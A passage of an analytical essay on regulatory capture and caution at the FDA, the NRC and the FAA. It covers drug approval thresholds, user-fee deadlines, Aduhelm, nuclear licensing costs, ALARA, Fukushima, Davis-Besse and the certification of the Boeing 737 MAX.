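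One senior FDA official told Seidman that economic analysis of the subject was "kind of ridiculous", but called Wardell's work important. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs, and FDA staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to block them. The agency began removing such bottlenecks, and in September 1974 Wardell testified that it had improved markedly. The head of its drug bureau, appearing with him, withdrew the agency's earlier denials of a lag. However, the Cato Institute's 1979 essay *Rx* argued that the lag had become worse since the late 1960s.

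This episode is some evidence that agencies sometimes loosen regulation, but the incentives Crawford describes were also clearly present. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said that his staff could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Roots of Progress quotes a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months in the early 1980s, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

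### How much error a trial should allow

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Something close to this later happened. Revlimid, a slightly altered version of thalidomide that treats blood cancers, was the second best-selling drug in the United States in 2019. People with a deadly disease can reasonably accept a danger that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill, as well as weaker evidence that a drug works.

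*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, models how much weaker the evidence required for approval should be. The figures below come from the 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that manufacturers used such thresholds for quality control before anyone applied them to medicine. They replace the fixed 2.5% with the rate that minimizes expected harm to patients.

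They start with two possibilities, which they treat as equally likely. Either the drug is useless and has side effects, or it works to a specified small degree. Each mistake has a cost per patient. For approving a useless drug they use the average harm from medical treatment, which they calculate as 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. For rejecting a drug that works they use the severity of the disease:

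severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted by how bad the disability is. For example, terminal cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519, and mild anaemia 0.005. The severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which is much milder on average because treatment is better.

Next comes the cost of the trial itself. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, each additional patient delays it for everyone else, and the model sets the cost of that delay at 4/100,000 of the loss from rejecting the drug altogether. Let N be the number of people with the disease, n the number of patients in each half of the trial, and r the severity divided by 0.07. The trial produces a score, and the regulator approves the drug if the score is above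 a cutoff λ. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a working one scores D, which grows with the size of the trial. Apart from a constant factor, the expected harm is

N·Φ(−λ) + rN·Φ(λ − D) + n(1 + 0.00004·rN)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the harm from approving useless drugs, the second the harm from rejecting good ones, and the third the cost of the trial. The best design is the pair of n and λ that makes the total smallest. For a trial of any given size, the best cutoff is

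λ = D/2 − ln(r)/D

so the more severe the disease, the lower the cutoff. For pancreatic cancer r is about 10 and the best trial has 1,027 patients in each half, which makes D about 2.83. The cutoff is then about 0.59, and a useless drug gets a score above that 27.9% of the time.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
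| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In their study of this trade-off, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they examined and too lax for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, the two most common on the list. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Roots of Progress, gives a one-sided summary of these results when he reads them as proof that the FDA is far too conservative, especially for severe diseases.

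The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one in ten pancreatic cancer drugs that reach a large trial works, instead of one in two, the best false-positive rate for a trial of the same size falls from 27.9% to about 8.5%, which is still more than three times the conventional rate. The model also assumes every drug has the same side effects, so a very toxic cancer drug would need a stricter test than the table suggests. It doesn't account for drugs with rare but catastrophic effects.

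It is also unclear what standard the FDA actually applies. The agency has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each of two independent trials, it will pass both only about 0.06% of the time. That is far stricter than the model's recommended standard, even for prostate cancer. But the FDA has often accepted a single trial for serious diseases, so in practice its standard already varies somewhat with severity.

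The agency has moved towards the model's statistical approach, which counts evidence from outside the trial towards the result. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the draft's treatment of this evidence as information gathered before the study instead of as somebody's subjective belief. Such information would help refine the assumption that half of all drugs work, but someone would still have to decide how much more error to allow when the disease is worse.

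### Deadlines and industry fees

The 1938 law had limited delay by treating a drug as approved if the FDA did not object. In 1992 Congress tried a milder remedy, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a target date. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it shortened the standard target to 10 months and kept the 6-month target for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. If the FDA misses a target, it breaks no law and the drug does not automatically go on sale.

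The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had been worth between about 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new law and later withdrew for safety reasons, and put its extreme upper limit at about 56,000 years lost. The lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm. They estimated the benefit by calculating what earlier access was worth to buyers and sellers in dollars and converting that into years of life, not by following patients and counting survivors. The result therefore assumes, like Peltzman's, that what people pay for a drug is a fair guide to the good it does.

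Daniel Carpenter, whose test for capture appeared earlier, studied whether the timing of a drug's approval was related to its later safety. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) used approval times for all the new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time.

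The obvious explanation is that reviewers rushed, and some rushing seems likely. Another is that they approve the easy drugs early and argue about the difficult ones until time runs out. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the result very well, because the most difficult drugs should go past the deadline, and drugs with additional time did better.

This is compatible with Philipson's estimate. Extra reviewers can save time on every application, while a fixed deadline makes reviewers careless about the few applications still unresolved when it arrives. If so, the FDA could preserve most of the benefit by keeping the extra reviewers and allowing short extensions in doubtful cases.

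Critics warned from the beginning that the fees would make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. The fees now pay for most of the agency's work on human drugs, and the fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it. The FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. These arrangements give the agency a reason to keep the companies satisfied, although the pressure is indirect, because a company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

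This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The industry deliberately pushed for faster reviews, but patients waiting for drugs wanted them too, and the best available estimate is that the public gained. The drugs approved just before the deadlines are more suspicious, but the cause may be a badly designed target that nobody lobbied to make dangerous.

### Aduhelm

The FDA can save time by asking for less evidence before approval and more afterwards. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, it accepts a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory measurement or similar sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients do better. The FDA first used this pathway for drugs for people with AIDS, who could not wait years for final results.

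Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is the best-known case of what can go wrong with accelerated approval. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis of fuller data found that a high dose had slightly slowed mental decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously that this evidence was insufficient. The agency granted Aduhelm accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because the drug reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, and three of the advisers resigned.

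Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and few patients ever took it. In 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit, so nobody knows whether the approval was a mistake. Accelerated approval is defensible if the company later provides the missing evidence, which Biogen never did.

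The case also looks more like capture than the fees do. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, even writing a joint briefing document for the advisers. Most accusations of capture lack such evidence of how officials behaved. But patients' groups had also campaigned hard for approval, and some FDA scientists believed in the drug. Congress responded by letting the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which addresses the missing evidence more than the close relationship.

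### Covid tests

In early 2020 the FDA became stricter just as delay became most harmful. Hospital and university laboratories ordinarily did not need the agency's permission to use tests they had developed themselves. Once the government declared a public health emergency for Covid-19 in early February, laboratories needed an emergency authorisation for a Covid test. The only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many of its kits had a faulty component. On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use their tests before authorisation. By then the virus had been spreading for weeks, and few people had been able to get tested.

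Tabarrok, in the passage that Roots of Progress quotes, blames the FDA for this and for delaying vaccines and rapid tests. He seems to be right about the laboratory tests. A faulty test can mislead people, but officials could compare it with others and withdraw it within weeks. They could not recover the weeks lost during an epidemic. It is much harder to say how many deaths the delay caused, because the CDC's mistake and supply shortages also held back testing.

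The FDA then made the opposite error in March 2020, when it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior review. Many turned out to be inaccurate, but the agency was able to correct the mistake quickly and began requiring evidence again in May.

### Faster reviews and political control since 2025

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new scheme, its latest, for reviews much faster than the user-fee targets require. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher promises selected companies a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency selects drugs that it considers important to national priorities. These can include affordability and domestic manufacturing, which are unrelated to how hard a drug's safety is to judge.

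The earlier targets applied to every company with the same kind of application, but officials can give a voucher to one company and refuse it to a rival. A few months' lead can be worth a great deal of money, so by Stigler's reasoning we should expect companies to compete for this favour. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each award would make favouritism easier to detect.

Disputes about the agency's independence make this a practical concern. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine division, resigned under pressure in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of spreading misinformation about vaccines. In December 2025 Richard Pazdur, a veteran cancer regulator, retired weeks after becoming head of the drug division, and news reports said that he had objected to aspects of the voucher scheme. The pressure in both cases came from politicians, not from the agency's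 reliance on industry fees. Politicians can push an agency to be too strict about one product and too lenient about another at the same time.

Some voucher drugs may deserve a very fast decision, particularly when the disease is deadly and the evidence is already clear. But Carpenter's results suggest that errors will concentrate among the drugs reviewers are still unsure about at the deadline, and a deadline of one or two months will leave more of those. Safety problems often take years to appear, so quick approvals in 2025 and 2026 are not yet evidence that the reviews were good enough.

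## Nuclear licensing

Companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. Critics say the agency's caution has made a fairly safe source of electricity too expensive to compete. But in 2001 the NRC let a reactor in Ohio keep running while acid ate a hole in its lid. In Japan, a lenient regulator helped cause the Fukushima disaster.

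### As low as reasonably achievable

The NRC limits radiation doses to 5 rem a year for a nuclear worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. A whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem. For about fifty years, operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits, a principle that other countries have adopted too (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

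ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which holds that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that a dose of 10 rem would give cancer to about one person in 100. Under the model, 1 rem would give it to one in 1,000. Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant for a year adds a dose of about 0.0001 rem, which would give it to one in ten million. The model also implies that total harm depends only on the total dose, measured in person-rem. It predicts about ten cancers, roughly half of them fatal, whether 10,000 people get 1 rem each or 100,000 get 0.1 rem each.

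This is hard to check at low doses because about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. Among 10,000 people, that is about 4,000 cases, and chance alone commonly moves the number up or down by about 50, which would hide the ten extra cases.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory concluded in 2025 that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. They favor raising the public limit to 0.5 rem, as the libertarian magazine Reason reports in *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). But most studies would miss an effect of the size that the linear no-threshold model predicts, even if it were real. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, which had a better chance of detecting one, found that deaths from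 solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers who had received less than 10 rem in total. In 2021, the NRC refused petitions to abandon the model because it saw no convincing evidence of a threshold, according to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*.

The model estimates the harm from a radiation dose but doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. Roots of Progress argues that "reasonable" came to mean whatever the industry could afford while keeping nuclear power about as cheap as its rivals, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than those rivals.

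Suppose coal and nuclear electricity both cost $60 per megawatt-hour, and a new building technique cuts the nuclear cost to $50. A regulator that considers any safety measure reasonable as long as nuclear power remains competitive can then demand another $10 of protection per megawatt-hour. The cost returns to $60 and customers save nothing. A large reactor produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, so the new measures cost $80 million a year. If they prevent 100 person-rem of radiation exposure a year, they avert about a twentieth of a death, which works out to $1.6 billion per life saved. Engineers also lose most of their reason to look for further savings.

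A fixed price on radiation exposure prevents this. The figure in NRC guidance is $5,200 per person-rem, or about $10 million per death avoided. At that price, preventing 100 person-rem a year is worth at most $520,000 a year, so customers keep nearly all of the $80 million. The no-threshold model fits such a price well because it treats every person-rem as equally harmful. Runaway spending therefore comes from the lack of a price, not from the model. The NRC set a price of $1,000 per person-rem for reactor discharges in 1975, so affordability was never its only standard.

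### Why American plants became expensive

Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. In IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), Brian Potter reports that American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Labour costs rose by 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988, while materials rose by 7.7% and general prices by 5.5%. More than half of the labour cost went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

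New rules were one reason for hiring them. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. According to a 1980 study that Potter cites, regulation raised plant costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Many new requirements also applied to half-built plants, so workers tore out finished work while other crews waited. A survey of workers found that nearly 75% of their hours were lost or unproductive, partly because they lacked tools and materials.

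Some of the rules addressed real dangers. Designers had ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and they had badly underestimated how common damaging tornadoes were. Experts also thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely until a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. If the government had frozen its rules in 1970, plants would have been cheaper, but these mistakes would have remained.

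*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987, although the reactor design they modelled stayed the same. Repeating a design didn't lower costs either, as the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs they examined.

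The same study examined why the direct cost of the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. In the first eleven years, the building's design did not change, but workers came to install 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. After 1987, the main cause was a new design by the manufacturer Westinghouse that cools the reactor by natural air flow in an emergency and needs a steel shell five times as thick.

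| Cause of the increase in containment costs, 1976–2017 | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Safety inspectors and procedures interfering with work on site | 30% |
| Other loss of productivity, such as poor supply of tools and low morale | 40% |
| Changes in design and procedure that required research and development | 30% |

Potter cites this study as evidence that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. The 30% refers only to the containment building, which makes up 3–4% of a plant's direct cost, and it covers the whole period up to 2017. It is also a poor measure of regulation's overall effect on costs. Safety rules influenced the designs and probably lowered morale, but companies might have paid for some of the safety work without being required to. Regulation was clearly a large cause of the cost increase, but nobody has shown that it caused most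 of the increase.

An earlier reform of licensing also disappointed. Companies used to get one licence to build a plant and another to run it, and could start building before the design was complete. In the 1990s, a new process replaced these with a single licence to build and run a plant whose design was already finished. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the abandoned VC Summer project in South Carolina, the approved design proved hard to build, and every departure from it needed several more layers of approval.

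### Does ALARA explain the cost?

Potter doubts that ALARA explains much of the increase, because every country and the US Navy have adopted it. The MIT Climate Portal reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build plants for under $3,000 per kilowatt, though there are few independent checks on the Chinese and South Korean costs. The Navy has built more than 500 reactor cores, and none of its personnel has received more than 10% of the annual dose limit. It still cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion in 2004 dollars.

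This shows that ALARA doesn't make reactors expensive everywhere. It may still have done so in the United States, if American officials interpreted "reasonable" more strictly. The Navy is also a weak test of the argument about absorbed savings, because it doesn't compete with coal and gas to sell electricity, and its nuclear ships have always cost more than conventional ones. Jack Devanney, who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, argues that the Navy and the NRC both reward people for avoiding problems instead of building cheaply. But he admits he can't name the regulations that cause the extra cost, and blames the combined effect of many small burdens.

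Public fear also kept the NRC from loosening its rules. The NRC once proposed to exempt materials that would expose nobody to more than 0.001 rem a year, so that it could spend its time on larger risks. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, five states banned such materials from their landfills, and the NRC gave up the policy.

### The harm from displacing nuclear power

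Our World in Data, a research website at Oxford, has compiled estimates of the deaths that each source of electricity causes through accidents and air pollution. The last column applies them to the 8 terawatt-hours that a large reactor produces in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for one reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 197 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 147 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
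| Hydropower | 1.3 | 10 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes Fukushima and about 430 deaths from Chernobyl. Using the World Health Organization's projection of up to 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl would roughly double the nuclear figure but would hardly change the comparison with coal. The coal figure is less certain because it is based on European plants, and a modern plant with good filters kills fewer people.

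If strict rules stopped a reactor that would have replaced a coal plant, as they probably often did in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps 200 more people died each year. The figure is about 20 if the reactor would have replaced gas, and almost zero if it would have replaced wind or solar power. The table is a good argument against making reactors safer regardless of cost. But nuclear power's death rate has been low under fairly strict rules, so the table gives little reason to assume that reactors would be as safe with much less oversight.

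### Fukushima and Davis-Besse

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

The commission found that TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could flood the site and cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but did not order it to act. In 1993 another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators that they did not need to prepare for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. The operators' trade association lobbied against new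 requirements because the operators feared lawsuits and the closure of existing plants. The agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture than any of the earlier ones. The public had an obvious interest in protection against a known danger, the rules moved away from that interest, and the commission documented how the industry brought this about. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. The correction also did harm, since most of the country's 54 reactors had not reopened more than a decade later.

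The NRC had its own failure at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In August 2001 it asked the owners of similar reactors to look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to delay the inspection until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the two sides settled on 16 February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the high-pressure cooling water.

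The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He added that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this and defended the staff's judgment of the risk. FirstEnergy had misled the agency about the condition of the reactor's lid and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

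Capture is harder to establish here than in Japan, because a regulator can be deceived without being captured. The agency could reasonably consider the owner's costs, as critics of ALARA want it to do more often, but it should not have let a fairly cheap inspection wait when its staff knew so little about the lid and an accident could have been enormously expensive.

### Faster licences since 2024

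Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024 with support from both parties. The law directs the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, charge developers of advanced reactors lower fees and strengthen its workforce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology, whereas the old statement mentioned only safety, security and the environment. Officials are now supposed to give benefits more weight, but a mission statement cannot force them to. The agency had completed 30 of the law's 36 milestones by the end of November 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025).

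President Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He told the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months, cut staff, and reconsider ALARA and the no-threshold model. According to the State of Oklahoma's summary of the order, the NRC must decide within 18 months whether a new reactor may be built and operated, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running.

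In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It kept the no-threshold model because it found no scientific basis for declaring any dose safe. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour and also to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable", as Texas Public Radio reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says that ALARA is imperfect but has kept doses very low, and that without it companies would lose their incentive to reduce doses below the limits.

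*NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (Mondaq, 2026) describes a "graded approach" that would replace ALARA and require more protection as doses rise. Operators would train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. A worker could receive 10 rem in one year, twice the usual limit, if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. For the public, operators could ignore projected doses below 0.025 rem a year. Above that level, they could compare the cost of further protection with its benefit, valued at a figure such as $5,200 per person-rem.

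The price is better than an undefined "reasonable", but the exemption is hard to reconcile with the model the NRC has kept. If 10,000 people each received 0.024 rem a year, the total would be 240 person-rem a year, and preventing it would be worth about $1.2 million annually. Under the exemption, an operator could skip a $100,000 measure that prevented this dose. Doses near existing plants are about 200 times lower, so the exemption matters mainly for new designs built closer to people. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and hopes that developers of small reactors will move faster. The proposal could take effect early in 2027.

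On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have authorised. E&E News reported in 2025 that an administration official had told the agency to expect to "rubber stamp" such reactors. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the final text states that nothing in the rule allows the NRC to skip an independent review.

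An NRC rule sets targets of 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity, for contested hearings, where opponents challenge a licence. It applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Hearings will start soon after the NRC accepts an objection, before its staff finish their technical review (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). That should save time, but opponents may have to argue before they have seen the staff's full findings. After public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations.

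In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that dates from 1957. The committee would concentrate on new or notable safety issues and stop routinely reviewing licence renewals and the agency's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the saving at about $390,000 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, one extra death every 26 years because of the lost reviews would cancel that saving. The rule was to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections by 17 December.

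### Is licensing faster, and is it still safe?

Some reviews have become faster. The NRC took about 41 months to review NuScale's first small reactor design, finishing in 2020, but approved a larger version in May 2025 after about 22 months. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, against an original plan of 27. The new rules can't explain much of the improvement, because both of the faster reviews began before the ADVANCE Act and the NuScale approval came only six days after the executive order. NuScale's second design also closely resembled its first. Not every review is speeding up, since the NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027. Faster licensing also won't solve the problems that builders met at Vogtle after they had a licence.

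It is too early to know whether safety has suffered. Meltdowns are so rare that several years without one would be very weak evidence of safety, so the NRC's ability to find mistakes is a better measure. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Congress gave the FDA money for more reviewers when it set deadlines for the agency in 1992, but the NRC is getting deadlines and fewer staff.

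The commissioners are also under more pressure. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, although Congress had designed the commission to be independent of the president. Commissioners who fear the same treatment have a reason to meet deadlines even when the staff have doubts, and Davis-Besse shows the danger of an agency giving way on timing. The NRC could check whether deadline pressure is weakening its reviews by asking outside engineers to repeat the review of a few quickly approved designs and publishing any serious flaws its staff missed.

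## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner before a US manufacturer can sell it. The agency lets the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking, because they know the aircraft better than any official. They and the FAA missed a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software that could force the plane into a dive, and two crashes killed 346 people. But US airlines have an excellent safety record, and some proposals for regulating AI use the FAA as their model.

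An airliner needs three certificates. The type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, the production certificate confirms that the factory can build it reliably, and the airworthiness certificate confirms that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A company that changes an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate and avoid some newer rules. Boeing did this with the MAX, the twelfth variation on a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings to pilots, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

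### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than fifty years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post in favour of delegation, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. The agency could not repeat Boeing's work even with several times as many people.

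In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the current system of delegated certification, which dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to run a certification unit. An experienced company such as Boeing appoints the unit's members, called authorised representatives, with little FAA involvement. Boeing pays and supervises them, but they act on the FAA's behalf.

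For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate, and it is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety. Boeing's engineers must show that the design meets each rule. The representatives decide whether it does for the delegated tasks, and the FAA decides for the rest. The FAA also reviews a selection of the representatives' work, chosen according to risk, and issues the type certificate itself.

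Before 2005, the FAA appointed these representatives individually, and they dealt directly with an FAA official. Under the new system, they go through Boeing managers, so the FAA's specialists have fewer questions to answer. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked this check.

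The division of tasks can also change during certification. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, for roughly 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 per engineer. The office was also responsible for Boeing's other airliners.

### The two crashes

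The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push it down repeatedly in normal flight.

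Boeing employees agreed in June 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing agreed.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so that at low speeds it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Within hours of approving this change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA certified the plane a year later.

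On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane, counteracted MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

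The FAA reminded pilots how to cut the power. In December, its analysts estimated that without a software fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did on 13 March. The original approval was a mistake made with poor information, but by December the FAA knew of one crash and had estimated the risk of more.

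### Capture, inexperience or missing information

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, called the FAA's weak oversight the "result of regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

There is some good evidence of capture. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on protecting the MAX's rudder cables and on protecting the 787 from lightning. In 2012 a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee advised the FAA on reforming certification, and the agency responded by expanding delegation. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this shows that the industry helped shift the policy. It is less clear that anyone knew the shift would harm the public, since US airlines had hardly had a fatal accident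 for years. The overruling of the specialists is stronger evidence, though neither of the disputed issues caused the MAX crashes.

Missing information explains the FAA's approval of MCAS better than deference to Boeing does. If the FAA had been willing to approve whatever Boeing wanted, Boeing would have had little reason to play down the software. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

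The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General similarly concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models.

Both Boeing and the FAA failed to pass on information. No single official was responsible for the whole aircraft. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 redesign because it affected their flight tests, but didn't tell the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing.

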